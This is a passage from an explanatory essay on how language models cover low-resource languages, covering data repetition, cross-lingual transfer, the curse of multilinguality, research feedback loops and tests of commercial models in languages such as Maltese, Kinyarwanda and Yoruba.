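effective tokens = U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1))) / λ]

where λ sets how quickly repetition loses its value. However long training goes on, the result never exceeds U × (1 + 1/λ). If λ were 0.1, for example, 2 billion tokens could never be worth more than 22 billion. The crossover rule leaves repetition out, so a language with little text might never reach the point that the rule predicts.

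Longpre and colleagues report how much text their collection has in six languages, and only English, Russian and French have more than 283 billion tokens. Chinese has 125 billion, so training would need to repeat the text once or twice. Hindi has 7.9 billion and would need 18 to 36 passes. Swahili has 770 million and would need 187 to 368. Other collections may have more text, but not enough to change the conclusion for Swahili.

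### What the crossover does not cover

All the languages in these tests were already in the multilingual starting model. English made up 5 per cent of its training text and most other large languages 1.4 per cent each. Swahili made up 0.72 per cent and Yoruba 0.06. If the model read 1 trillion tokens, as the appendix reports, that is about 7 billion tokens of Swahili and 600 million of Yoruba. (One passage in the main text gives the total as 1 billion tokens, which is far too few for a model meant to reflect real practice.)

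The study therefore does not show whether a team should adapt a released model or train a new one when the released model does not cover its language. The adapted model would presumably start with a smaller advantage and lose it sooner, but nobody measured this. The new model would also have little text to train on. The work on Tangkhul and on word lists, where fine-tuning an existing model helped, is better evidence for this case.

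Longpre and Ebrahimi's summary for Google, also called *ATLAS* (2026), says the exact thresholds depend on the base model and its mixture of languages. Many released models have now been trained on 15 trillion tokens or more, which probably makes them harder for a new model to outperform than the one in the study.

Longpre and colleagues also compared models of equal size, but a team choosing between the two routes doesn't have to. It might be able to afford either to train a 2-billion-parameter model from scratch or to adapt an 8-billion-parameter model that someone else paid to train. The larger model may well be better, even if the smaller one has been trained past its crossover. Loss is an imperfect guide here too, because it measures how well a model predicts the next word, and the clinic team cares more about putting urgent messages in the right order.

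### Which languages help each other?

A team with little text can add a second language to its training data. To find out which ones help, Longpre and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter models on two languages in equal parts and compared them with models trained on one. Suppose a model trained only on Catalan reaches a certain loss after *d* tokens, and a model trained on Catalan and Spanish reaches the same loss on Catalan after *b* tokens in all. The transfer score from Spanish to Catalan is then

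(2*d* − *b*) / *d*

If *b* is exactly twice *d*, both models were trained on the same amount of Catalan, so the Spanish neither helped nor hurt and the score is 0. The score is positive if training on Spanish reduced the amount of Catalan text needed and negative if it increased that amount.

The researchers set *d* at 42 billion tokens. They measured the score directly for about 80 pairs. For the rest of the 1,444, they trained a multilingual model further on one language at a time and estimated the scores from how its loss in each language changed. The statistical model they used for these estimates explained 85 per cent of the variation in the measured pairs. Related languages such as Swedish and Norwegian, or Indonesian and Malay, helped each other. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, French for 16 and Spanish for 13. Longpre and Ebrahimi suggest that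 this has more to do with the quality and variety of web text in these languages than with the languages themselves.

A shared script mattered more than a shared language family. The average score was −0.23 for pairs with the same script and −0.39 for pairs with different scripts. Both averages are negative, so adding a randomly chosen language usually slowed learning. With the same script, a model needed about 94 billion tokens to reach the target instead of 84 billion. Urdu and Pashto did worse with every partner tested.

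Help also went in one direction more often than expected. Across all pairs, how much one language helped another barely predicted how much it was helped in return (the correlation was −0.11), although closely related languages with the same script usually helped each other about equally. A team whose language helped a Hindi model therefore cannot assume that Hindi will help a model for its own language. Badly matched pairs hurt the performance of larger models less.

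### How many languages should share a model?

The transfer score combines two effects: what one language teaches the model about another, and how much the two compete for the same parameters. Longpre and colleagues separated them with a formula for the loss in one language when K languages share a model equally:

loss = L + A × K^φ / N^α + B × K^ψ / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens per language, and L is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and text. The second term is the loss from having too few parameters. Its exponent φ was 0.11, so this loss grows slowly as more languages share the model, an effect known as the curse of multilinguality. The third term is the loss from having too little text. Its exponent ψ was −0.04, so each language needs slightly less text of its own when the model is also trained on others.

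To cover four times as many languages without any of them getting worse, a developer needs 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as many tokens. The number of tokens grows more slowly than the number of languages, so each language needs 32 per cent less text than before. Computing is multiplied by about 3.84 (1.4 × 2.74), slightly less than the fourfold increase in languages. For twice as many languages, Longpre and Ebrahimi give 1.18 times the parameters and 1.66 times the tokens.

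The curse is therefore mild for developers who can make the model bigger. It is worse for those who want a model small enough to run on a phone or a cheap graphics card, because they cannot add parameters. A bigger model also costs users more, since one with 1.4 times as many parameters is about 40 per cent more expensive to run on every message, whatever the language.

These figures come from mixtures of at most 50 languages in equal shares, so they don't cover a model for 200 languages. Most of those languages have too little text to fill an equal share without a great deal of repetition.

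### The case for separate models

Research on Finnish provided an early argument for training a model on a single language. Google's multilingual BERT covered Finnish, but Virtanen, Kanerva and colleagues (2019), in *Multilingual is not enough*, found that it often did no better than older methods. They trained a new model, FinBERT, from scratch on news, online discussions and web pages. Filtering out duplicated, machine-generated and other poor-quality text had reduced this data from 13.5 billion to 3.3 billion words and punctuation marks.

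| Task | Best older method | Multilingual BERT | FinBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling parts of speech (accuracy, FinnTreeBank) | 96.7% | 95.9% | 98.4% |
| Finding names in technology news (F1) | 86.8 | 90.3 | 92.4 |
| Finding names in Wikipedia (F1) | 79.9 | 76.2 | 81.5 |

FinBERT's tokenizer produced 1.43 tokens per Finnish word, compared with 1.97 for multilingual BERT, although FinBERT's vocabulary was half the size. Training took about 12 days on eight GPUs, which a university with access to a national supercomputer could manage even in 2019.

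Training a separate model worked better for Finnish because a large collection of Finnish text was available. FinBERT was trained on about 30 times as much Finnish text as multilingual BERT, which had only Wikipedia. Wu and Dredze's single-language models also had only Wikipedia, and they nearly always did worse than the multilingual one. The comparison between FinBERT and multilingual BERT therefore does not show that sharing a model with 103 other languages caused the weaker results for Finnish.

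FinBERT's success also fits the ATLAS rule, though FinBERT and ATLAS used different kinds of training. The rule predicts that a model with 110 million parameters trained from scratch will overtake an adapted one after about 31 billion tokens. Judging by its batch sizes and number of training steps, FinBERT was trained on about 137 billion tokens, or roughly 30 passes through its text. Training from scratch is most likely to be worthwhile for small models that only need to label or sort text.

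For models that write text, recent evidence favours building separate models from a shared one. Zamir and colleagues built their 4-billion-parameter models for Chichewa and Māori on Gemma, and these beat a general model nearly seven times their size. Carvalho, a 1.3-billion-parameter model for Galician and European Portuguese, began as an English model. According to *Tucano 2 Cool*, Carvalho's developers trained it further on more than 6 billion words of the two closely related languages, with a tokenizer built for both, and it writes Galician well. Galician benefits here from its relation to Portuguese, a much larger language that uses the same script.

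Tucano, a Brazilian family of models with up to 2.4 billion parameters, is a better test of training from scratch. Its developers trained it on up to 500 billion tokens of Portuguese, about twice the crossover that the ATLAS rule predicts for its largest model. By that rule, it should beat a multilingual model of the same size adapted to Portuguese. Almeida and colleagues tested Tucano but reported its results separately because it responded differently to their prompts, possibly due to too little training. This makes it difficult to compare Tucano fairly with Curió.

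Bari and colleagues compared the two routes more directly. They adapted Llama 2 to Arabic and also trained a model of the same size, 7 billion parameters, from random weights. The new model did clearly better on Arabic and English exam questions, but it was also trained on more text. Llama 2 had started with 2 trillion tokens, mostly English, and the new model with 4 trillion tokens of English, before both were trained on the same Arabic and English mixture. In smaller trials, training on both languages from the beginning had sometimes slowed learning in both. So even with up to 1,024 GPUs and 540 billion tokens of Arabic, the team trained an English model first and then adapted it.

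## Does a released model determine who takes part in research on a language?

Suppose a graduate student near the clinic wants to study how patients describe pain in the local language. If a released model covers the language, the student can fine-tune it on labelled messages in an afternoon, then publish the results and the messages. Other researchers can use the messages as a test set, and a few classmates may take up the subject. The next company to build a multilingual model then has data in the language and can find people to check the output. If no released model covers the language, the student may spend a year collecting text, or decide to work on English instead.

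Many researchers believe in some version of a feedback loop in which a released model makes research cheaper, the research produces datasets and trained people, and these attract the next model. *Large Multimodal Models for Low-Resource Languages* (Lupaşcu, Rogoz and colleagues, 2025) describes the data part of this loop, in which languages with datasets attract research that produces more datasets. If the loop is strong, a company that leaves out a language holds back research on it for years, whereas a weak loop would mean that companies mostly follow choices that governments, universities and speakers have already made.

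### Six classes of language

In *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020) sorted 2,485 languages into six classes. They measured raw text by the number of Wikipedia pages and labelled data by the number of datasets in two large catalogues.

| Class | Name | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left-Behinds | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
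| 1 | Scraping-Bys | 222 | 1.0 billion | Bhojpuri, Fijian |
| 2 | Hopefuls | 19 | 300 million | Zulu, Irish |
| 3 | Rising Stars | 28 | 1.1 billion | Indonesian, Ukrainian |
| 4 | Underdogs | 18 | 1.6 billion | Russian, Korean |
| 5 | Winners | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Japanese |

Joshi and colleagues open by comparing Dutch, with 29 million native speakers, and Somali, with 18 million. Dutch had 2 million Wikipedia articles and 69 catalogued datasets, while Somali had 5,500 articles and two datasets. Joshi and colleagues saw pre-trained multilingual models as a way to narrow such gaps, because these models need labelled data in only some languages. But they did not expect every language to benefit, since pre-training requires raw text. They thought pre-training had helped class 3 languages because they had plenty of text, but would make "the 'poor poorer'" in class 0, where languages had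 almost none.

Joshi and colleagues also ranked languages by how many papers mentioned them at each of the field's conferences. The typical class 1 language ranked 372nd at ACL, the main annual conference, and 261st at LREC, a conference on language resources. They concluded that LREC and the smaller workshops were the most inclusive venues for every class, but their figures do not support this for class 0 at LREC, where those languages typically ranked 811th, compared with 725th at ACL.

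### Research outside the main conferences

Much of the research on smaller languages never reaches the ACL Anthology, the main archive for natural language processing. In *Some Languages are More Equal than Others*, Ranathunga and de Silva (2022) checked where the work cited in surveys of Sinhala, Sindhi and Hausa had appeared, and found very little of it in the Anthology. Sinhala papers mostly appeared at regional engineering conferences and Sindhi papers in regional journals. A Google Scholar search for "Sinhala" and "natural language processing" gave 1,130 results, while 100 papers in the Anthology mentioned the language. The search results include irrelevant papers, but probably not enough to explain such a large difference.

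Ranathunga and de Silva, who work in Sri Lanka, suggest several reasons why research on a language may not appear in the ACL Anthology. Reviewers distrust methods tested only on a little-known language. Travel to conferences is expensive and visas are hard to get. Many of the workshops that welcome such papers are missing from the indexes universities use to judge their staff. A count based on the Anthology can therefore make a language look almost unstudied even when it has an active research community at home.

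### How closely do data, models and research go together?

Ranathunga, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages*, compared the number of datasets for 64 languages with the number of Google Scholar results for each language's name and "neural machine translation". The correlation was 0.88, so the number of datasets accounted for about 77 per cent of the variation in the number of search results.

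They also noticed that research on some languages rose after particular events. Results for Sinhala and Nepali climbed from about 2018–19, around the time a translation test set for both came out. Results for Gujarati rose from 2019, when an annual translation competition added the language. This timing is a little more informative than a correlation because it gives some idea of what came first. But research on neural translation was growing quickly overall, and the researchers picked most of these languages because they already had unusually many results for their class.

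*Shoulders of Giants*, a 2024 study by Ranathunga and colleagues, reports the highest correlation, 0.997, between the numbers of models and datasets that Hugging Face listed for each language. But English alone could produce a figure like this. If 199 languages each had between 0 and 1,000 models and between 0 and 1,000 datasets, with no relation between the two numbers, and English had 50,000 of each, the correlation across all 200 would still be above 0.99. The rank correlation of 0.91 that Massoud and Ahmadi found between text collections and models is better evidence because one extreme language cannot distort it this way.

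Research depends on material that others have released. In a sample of 355 papers, *Shoulders of Giants* found that 98.9 per cent reused existing data, code or models. Researchers are less consistent about sharing what they make themselves. Missing datasets and dead links were more common in papers on low-resource languages. Ranathunga and de Silva found publicly released datasets for only about 11 per cent of the Sinhala papers they examined. Two groups each started a Sinhala WordNet, a kind of dictionary that links words by meaning, but neither finished, and neither version is now available.

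### Counts from 2025 and 2026

Newer counts show rapid growth but large differences between languages. *The Rise of AfricaNLP* (Belay, Hussen and colleagues, 2025) reports 21 papers on African languages by 78 authors in 2006, and 287 papers by 1,103 authors in 2024. The table shows some of its totals for 2005 to 2025. The last column shows whether the language was included in either of the two most widely used multilingual models of the period, Google's multilingual BERT and Facebook's XLM-RoBERTa.

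| Language | Speakers | Papers | In either model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 57 million | 204 | yes |
| Swahili | 150 million | 140 | yes |
| Yoruba | 46 million | 84 | yes |
| Hausa | 77 million | 73 | yes |
| Zulu | 27 million | 40 | no |
| Igbo | 31 million | 39 | no |
| Xhosa | 19 million | 28 | yes |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 121 million | 25 | no |

Belay and colleagues list 17 languages with more than 20 papers. I leave out Twi, whose suspiciously high count of 105 may include papers about Twitter. Of the other 16, the seven covered by either model have a median of 73 papers, compared with 28 for the nine covered by neither. The loop would produce such a gap, but Belay and colleagues count four of the seven (Amharic, Swahili, Yoruba and Afrikaans) among the African languages that researchers took up earliest, from 2005 onwards, more than a decade before either model existed.

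Alabi, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Charting the Landscape of African NLP*, found about 47 papers on African languages in 2019 and more than 207 in 2023. They point out that major models such as Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not officially support any African language. Research can therefore grow quickly without official support from the best-known models, although in this case researchers could build on other released models, including XLM-RoBERTa. They suggest that new datasets and models, community groups and funding all contributed to the growth, but do not try to separate their effects.

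Research is spread just as unevenly across languages outside Africa. Lupaşcu and colleagues reviewed 117 studies of models that combine text with images, sound or video in languages they classed as low-resource. Hindi appeared in 31 studies and Malayalam in 19, while 42 of the 96 languages covered appeared in only one.

All these counts miss papers that do not name their language. Massoud and Ahmadi found that only 28 per cent of the 80,314 papers in the ACL Anthology up to July 2026 named a language in the title or abstract.

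### Do models follow research?

Google and Facebook mostly chose languages that already had data. Ranathunga and de Silva applied Joshi and colleagues' classes to a longer list of languages and checked how many were in multilingual BERT or XLM-RoBERTa.

| Class | Languages | In either model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,134 | 2 |
| 1 | 130 | 11 |
| 2 | 97 | 43 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 22 | 21 |
| 5 | 7 | 7 |

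Their data come from late 2021, after both models were released, so some of the text may have come after the models. But Google chose the languages for multilingual BERT by the size of their Wikipedias, so for that model the text came first.

Wealth affects how much text a language has. Ranathunga and de Silva found a correlation of 0.56 between the size of a language's Wikipedia and the combined income of its speakers. About half of the widely spoken, institutionally supported languages missing from both models were African.

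Government money can also start research long before there is a model. Lupaşcu and colleagues describe how the United States paid for large Arabic projects after the attacks of 11 September 2001. These produced translation and speech tools that researchers still build on. Having a model may also not be enough to attract research. Google included Ukrainian in multilingual BERT in 2018, but according to Lupaşcu and colleagues the language received little attention until Russia's invasion in 2022, which brought Western funding, a research centre and many new datasets. Massoud and Ahmadi credit institutions and community projects for the large resources of Basque and Welsh, which have few speakers. These cases fit Occhini and colleagues' finding that languages with institutional support have far more models.

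XLM-RoBERTa, Google Translate and Wikipedia all included Sinhala, yet researchers still called it low-resource. Ranathunga and de Silva blame unshared data and research groups that hardly worked together. They add that pre-trained models had recently begun to help. So a released model is neither necessary for research on a language nor enough to produce much of it. It may still speed up research, but these figures don't show by how much.

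### How to measure the effect of a release

The best available test would compare languages that a developer only just included with languages it only just left out. Multilingual BERT suits this because Google took roughly the 100 languages with the largest Wikipedias. Languages ranked 95th and 105th probably had similar amounts of text, but only one of them got a model. If A is the average number of papers a year on the languages just included and B is the average for those just left out, then

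effect = (A after − A before) − (B after − B before)

Suppose A rises from 10 to 25 papers a year and B from 8 to 15. The release would account for 8 extra papers a year (15 − 7). The subtraction removes growth that both groups share, such as growth from rising interest in small languages. It works only if the two groups would have grown by the same amount without the release, which researchers could partly check by comparing their growth in earlier years.

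The comparison is also difficult because few languages are near the cut-off, and most of those have only a handful of papers. There was little time for a difference to show, since XLM-RoBERTa appeared about a year later and covered several languages that Google had left out, including Amharic, Hausa and Sinhala. The release of Google's model can also affect research on the languages it left out. Researchers can adapt the model to one of these languages, which would make the measured effect too small. They can also switch from a left-out language to one that has a model, which would make the effect look larger even if the total amount of research stayed the same.

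Xhosa and Zulu are closely related official languages of South Africa, and Facebook included Xhosa in XLM-RoBERTa but not Zulu, which makes the two a fairly good comparison. Belay and colleagues' counts give about 1.5 papers per million speakers for both, so Xhosa shows no sign of an advantage. However, this is only one pair, and the counts include many years before the model existed. No published study appears to have made this comparison properly across many languages.

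### Research on a language and research by its speakers

A released model lets anyone run experiments on a language, including people who do not speak it. A paper that tests a model in 200 languages counts as research on all 200. Alabi and colleagues found 2,271 African languages and dialects in their collection of papers, but more than 70 per cent appeared in fewer than five papers. They also rank countries by how many papers cover a language spoken there, and Mozambique comes first with 347. But Belay and colleagues' list of the hundred or so institutions that appear most often on papers about African languages includes none from Mozambique.

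About a third of the institutions on that list are African, including six of the first eleven. The University of Pretoria leads with 53 papers, ahead of Carnegie Mellon University in the United States with 44. Much of the money comes from abroad. Authors most often thanked the US National Science Foundation, in 52 papers, and Google, in 47, followed by South Africa's National Research Foundation, in 42.

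Research on Arabic has a similar mix of affiliations. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Arabic Natural Language Processing Research* (2026) counted 519 affiliations in Saudi Arabia, 463 in the United States and 266 in Egypt. Only 36 per cent of the papers had the information needed for this count, so the true share of countries such as Iraq, Sudan and Yemen may be higher.

Affiliations are an imperfect guide to who speaks a language, because many researchers work abroad on their first language, and a university in Pretoria may employ people who speak none of the languages they study. For the field as a whole, *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'* (2026) had to rely on figures from 2017, when 55 per cent of the ACL's members were in the Americas, 23 per cent in Asia or Oceania, and 19 per cent in Europe, Africa and the Middle East combined. The figures give no separate share for Africa.

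### Masakhane and community research

The best-known attempt to bring speakers into research is Masakhane, a network of researchers working on African languages. According to the 2021 translation survey, it covered more than 38 African languages within about two years. Multilingual BERT and XLM-RoBERTa together included only about ten African languages, so most of this work began without a general-purpose model that covered the language. Free translation software probably helped, because it lets beginners train a small system.

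Later work looks more like the loop, in which a released model helps researchers produce another. Masakhane's members created MasakhaNER, a dataset for finding names in African-language news. Other researchers, including Alabi, trained XLM-RoBERTa further on African languages and released the result as AfroXLMR. Belay and colleagues then used AfroXLMR to sort sentences from research papers in their survey. XLM-RoBERTa helped African researchers produce AfroXLMR, but they also had an organised community and outside funding.

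Community projects do not always represent the people they are meant to serve. *Building Better* (2024) reports that researchers who cannot find native speakers of a language variety online sometimes recruit people from the same broad region who do not speak it. The resulting dataset can count as community work but contain the wrong dialect.

*Beyond Good Intentions* (Ousidhoum, Zambare and Abdalla, 2026) examined the justifications given in 100 papers on multilingual and low-resource research. Serving a particular community was a stated goal in 55 per cent of the papers, and reducing inequality in 48 per cent. Most papers explained how the work was supposed to achieve its goal, but 42 per cent relied on weak support such as anecdotes, perceived threats or the authors' own earlier papers. Large technology companies owned about a fifth of the datasets, models and other products. Ousidhoum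 and colleagues selected the papers by starting from well-known ones and searching for words such as "revival" and "decolonization", which probably raised the share with grand claims. They also read mainly the abstracts and introductions, where authors tend to make their broadest claims.

Ousidhoum and colleagues also question whether large community projects lead to research careers. The number of papers in the ACL Anthology with more than 15 authors rose from 9 in 2019 to 135 in 2025. Since 2015, such papers have accounted for about 0.5 per cent of all papers but about 2 per cent of new authors, and these new authors had almost no chance of publishing again. This is a serious concern for students who join such projects to start a career. But the figures cover large collaborations of every kind, including those on English, and people who first published in 2025 have had little time to publish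 again. Some may also have continued in regional journals and conferences that the Anthology leaves out.

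## Do commercial models serve the languages that open models leave out?

If no released model covers the patients' language, the clinic team can still try a company's closed model. That only helps if it handles the language well, and companies have more reason to improve their models in some languages than in others.

### When does a language pay?

A firm gains from supporting a language when the extra revenue exceeds the extra cost. Only new customers bring extra revenue, so bilingual people who already pay to use the service in English add none. The costs include acquiring text, testing, moderation and legal compliance.

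As an invented example, suppose a large language has 50 million speakers, and 2 per cent of them would become new customers worth $20 each over the life of a model. A small language has 1 million speakers, and 1 per cent of them would become new customers worth $10 each. Training a separate model costs $5 million, text for one language costs $50,000, and testing, moderation and compliance cost another $300,000.

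| | Large language | Small language |
|---|---|---|
| Extra revenue | $20 million | $100,000 |
| Profit from a separate model, with text paid for out of the $5 million | $14.7 million | −$5.2 million |
| Profit from adding the language to an existing model, with full support | $19.65 million | −$250,000 |
| Profit from adding text only, if all the customers still come | $19.95 million | $50,000 |

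The large language is profitable in every case. The small one could never justify its own model, but it comes much closer to covering its costs when added to a model the firm is already building. If the firm only adds text, it makes money as long as more than half of the expected customers still sign up. This may be one reason companies list so many languages without publishing test results for them.

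The example assumes that adding a language does not make a model worse at the others. This is roughly right for large models, since Longpre and colleagues found that bigger models can support more languages with little loss in performance.

### Why recognising a rare language brings a firm little

Before a company can collect text in a language, its software has to recognise the language. Dent, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?*, explain why this often fails. Many programs combine how well a text fits each language with how common the language is overall. Suppose English makes up 40 per cent of all text and a rare language one millionth, and a sentence fits the rare language 100 times better:

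English: 0.4 × 10⁻⁴ = 4 × 10⁻⁵

Rare language: 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸

The program puts the odds at 4,000 to 1 that the sentence is in English. If the same sentence came from an online group where half the posts are in English and half are in the rare language, the odds would be 100 to 1 in favor of the rare language.

Making the program more sensitive can instead fill its results with pages in other languages. Suppose a crawl of 100 billion pages contains 10,000 in the rare language. A program that finds 99 per cent of them but wrongly flags 0.01 per cent of all other pages returns 9,900 correct pages and 10 million wrong ones.

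Dent and colleagues typed a sentence into Google Translate in Louisiana Creole, which a few thousand people speak. The sentence means "I just made this example to show why it does not work". The software labelled it as Bambara, a West African language, and translated the word for "why" as "coffee". Users can change the label by hand, but only to a language that Google supports.

Using the context, such as the group in which someone posted a message, would often solve this. Dent and colleagues argue that companies have little reason to do so, because their software already works for the languages that make money. Once a platform recognises a language, its users may also expect moderation and abuse detection in that language, and coordinating the teams to provide these can take more work than the technical side. The social media platforms also hold much of the best everyday text in rare languages.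 The argument fits the invented example, in which support costs six times as much as text, but Dent and colleagues offer no company accounts to show the real costs.

### The public-good argument

Economists call a good non-rival if one person's use doesn't reduce the amount left for others, and excludable if the owner can keep out people who don't pay. A model's weights are non-rival because a school can use a copy without taking anything from a clinic. They are also excludable because the owner can keep them private and charge for access.

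The argument for public support is that firms cannot collect everything a model is worth to society. Suppose good support for the small language above would be worth $1 million to its clinics, schools and researchers, but the firm could collect only $100,000 of that. If the support cost $350,000 to provide, society would gain $650,000, but the firm would lose $250,000 and so would not provide it.

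In Zhang and Zhang's economic model (*Beyond Private or Public*, 2026), a firm restricts access until the extra profit from doing so equals what it loses in future users, technology and reputation. The firm ignores benefits to everyone else, so it keeps its model more closed than would be best for society. The paper does not discuss individual languages.

They also score model families on a "Public Goods Index", which averages spare capacity, openness and net benefit to others. Llama scores 0.77, Qwen 0.63, Claude 0.54, Gemini 0.52 and ChatGPT 0.38. The open-weight families lead partly because openness is a third of the score. Without it, Llama still comes first, but Claude and Gemini overtake Qwen, so the ranking is weak evidence that open models do more good.

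The case for under-supply also assumes that speakers gain a lot from using their own language, which is less certain where nearly all of them are comfortable in a larger one. It assumes that no government or foundation is already paying, and that the firm cares mainly about direct revenue, although some companies add languages for prestige or to attract users to other products. Serving a model also costs money, even if copying it is free, because every message uses computing. Tests can show whether firms in fact neglect small languages.

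### Commercial models in Europe's languages

Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that commercial models do not serve the languages that open models leave out. In *Language Equality has a Price*, they tested nine models in 30 languages: the 24 official languages of the European Union, plus Arabic, Chinese, Russian, Serbian, Turkish and Ukrainian. Two models were closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The other seven were open-weight models with 8 billion to 675 billion parameters.

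Each model played 14 dialogue games, usually with a copy of itself. In one, a player describes a word without using forbidden words. In another, two players negotiate how to divide a set of items. A program enforces the rules and determines who succeeded, so nobody has to write reference answers in 30 languages. The final score, out of 100, is the share of games a model finished without breaking the rules, multiplied by how well it did in those games. Each model played 400 rounds per language (380 in Chinese), for a total of about 108,000 rounds across all models.

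The researchers had one AI model translate the games' instructions and another check them. Native speakers then checked six of the languages.

To measure a language's economic weight, Hakimov and colleagues took each country where it is an official language and calculated

GDP × speakers / population

They then added up the results. For example, Ireland has a GDP of $609 billion and 21.7 per cent of its people speak Irish, so Irish has a weight of $132 billion. This overstates the demand for Irish, since nearly all of its speakers also use English.

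| Language | Economic weight | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Best open-weight model | Average of seven open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | $34,425 billion | 91.8 | 84.4 | 68.2 | 54.4 |
| German | $5,693 billion | 90.7 | 85.5 | 70.1 | 52.3 |
| Irish | $132 billion | 84.9 | 76.3 | 40.5 | 26.3 |
| Latvian | $42 billion | 91.8 | 79.9 | 61.9 | 44.7 |
| Estonian | $28 billion | 92.3 | 81.8 | 65.5 | 41.6 |
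| Maltese | $22 billion | 92.0 | 75.6 | 64.3 | 33.0 |

Both closed models beat every open-weight model in all 24 EU languages. The open-weight models tended to do better in languages with more economic weight, with rank correlations from 0.22 to 0.78, though only the two strongest correlations were statistically significant. The closed models showed no consistent trend, with correlations of −0.13 and −0.02. The amount of web text in a language also correlated with the open-weight scores (0.72) but hardly at all with the closed ones, even though Irish and Maltese each have less than 2 billion words in the collections that Hakimov and colleagues checked, compared with about 35 trillion for English.

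The strongest objection to worrying about which languages have a released model is that commercial models serve the languages left out. A clinic in Malta that only needs a working service in Maltese can buy one, and GPT-5.4 played the games as well in Maltese as in English.

Some of the scores are faulty. In a game about sorting objects, all nine models scored between 0 and 5 in Spanish and Portuguese, while GPT-5.4 scored 99 or 100 in every other language. The researchers attribute such results to errors in reading the models' answers. Spanish and Portuguese are spoken in large economies, so these errors could have hidden a link between wealth and performance, but the correlations would still be close to zero without the two languages (about −0.07 for GPT-5.4 and 0.14 for Claude Opus 4.8).

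The comparison also leaves out EuroLLM and other EU-funded models, which their developers built for these languages. Some of the open-weight models were small, but size does not fully explain their scores, since the largest, Mistral Large 3, averaged 40.5 and a 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 averaged 50.3.

Hakimov and colleagues conclude that equal performance is possible, but that public web text alone is not enough to achieve it. The second point is an inference, because neither company publishes its training data. The companies may have trained their closed models on text that other developers lack, or they may have made better use of the same public text.

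### African, South Asian and Indigenous languages

Maltese has few speakers and a small economy behind it, but it is an official EU language, so translators produce a steady supply of laws and other documents in it. Kinyarwanda has about 13 million speakers, 25 times as many as Maltese. But Rwanda's whole GDP is about $14 billion, so Kinyarwanda has less economic weight than Maltese by GDP, and it lacks a comparable supply of translated documents. Results from Europe may therefore be a poor guide to languages like Kinyarwanda.

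Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, tested 53 closed and open models in 30 languages, including Kinyarwanda, Tigrinya, Assamese, Nepali, Quechua, Guarani and Fijian. Each model translated 100 English sentences into a language and then back, and three AI judges scored how much of the meaning survived. On a sample of 300 translations, the judges' average scores correlated at 0.78 with those of professional human raters.

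Translation quality closely followed a language's share of the web pages in Common Crawl, with a correlation of 0.86 on a logarithmic scale. Translations were much worse for languages with little text, but the gap narrowed as companies released new models. The correlation covers closed and open models together, so it does not show how much worse the closed models alone did on these languages.

The models did much worse at spotting grammatical errors. The best scored 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one Fijian example, most of the models used to select the sentences missed that "we ate the fish" needs *kania* (to eat something) instead of *kana* (to eat). But linguists had written these sentences to fool AI models and kept the hardest, so the low scores do not mean that the models fail at ordinary grammar. Burkert and colleagues also left out languages without a settled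 written standard, such as Kurdish, where models may have more trouble.

*Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on medical questions, which are closer to the clinic's needs. The model scored 73 in English, 52 in Swahili, 48 in Wolof, 46 in Yoruba and 45 in Zulu. It also scored only 58 in French and 57 in German, so part of the gap is between English and other languages in general. The smaller GPT-5 mini beat GPT-5 in Swahili and Zulu, which suggests that the scores depend on more than knowledge of the language.

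Progress has been uneven too. *AfriScience-MT* (2026) tested how well models translate scientific text between English and six African languages. The table compares two generations of Google's Gemini, both tested with the same set-up.

| Language | Gemini 1.5, from English | Gemini 3.1, from English | Gemini 3.1, into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 52.0 | 62.9 | 70.3 |
| Hausa | 57.5 | 62.0 | 65.6 |
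| Northern Sotho | 50.2 | 55.4 | 64.4 |
| Luganda | 40.1 | 48.8 | 55.9 |
| Amharic | 39.1 | 41.7 | 64.9 |
| Yoruba | 18.9 | 20.0 | 55.7 |

Gemini improved by nearly 11 points in Zulu but hardly at all in Yoruba. Some of the low Yoruba score may come from tone marks, which writers often leave out. In all six languages, Gemini 3.1 did better when translating into English, the direction that matters for the clinic's tool.

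The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) also found that reading African languages is easier for models than writing them. The older Gemini 2.0 sorted texts by topic about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English. Patients' informal messages may be harder to sort.

Closed models again lead in South Asian languages. *IndicIFEval* (2026) measured how well models follow instructions in 14 languages of the region. In every language, the four closed models had a smaller gap between their English score and their score in that language than the two open-weight models did. The open-weight models' gap was about 3 points in Hindi but reached 18 in languages such as Odia and Sanskrit. The best open-weight model had 27 billion parameters, so larger ones might have done better.

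For smaller languages, there are often no test results for commercial models. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026) sets out a plan to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, among others, on Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama, two languages of Namibia. Oshikwanyama, also called Kuanyama, is among the languages at the bottom of Occhini and colleagues' ranking. Until someone runs such a test, a clinic there would have to find out for itself how well the models handle these languages.

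The evidence so far suggests that closed models serve the official languages of Europe well and do better than open ones in many larger languages elsewhere, but that outside Europe they still do worse in languages with little text.

### What a closed model withholds

If a closed model reads the patients' language well, the clinic team may not need the weights. It can give the model instructions and a few labelled examples, and sometimes pay the owner to fine-tune it. If the model reads the language badly, the team cannot fix this by adding tokens for the language or continuing pre-training on its own messages, and the owner may see no profit in fixing it.

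Researchers also have less room to experiment with commercial translation services, because they cannot control which language the software falls back on. The planned Namibian test includes open translation models that support neither language, but the researchers can set these models to treat the text as a related Bantu language and see how well that works.

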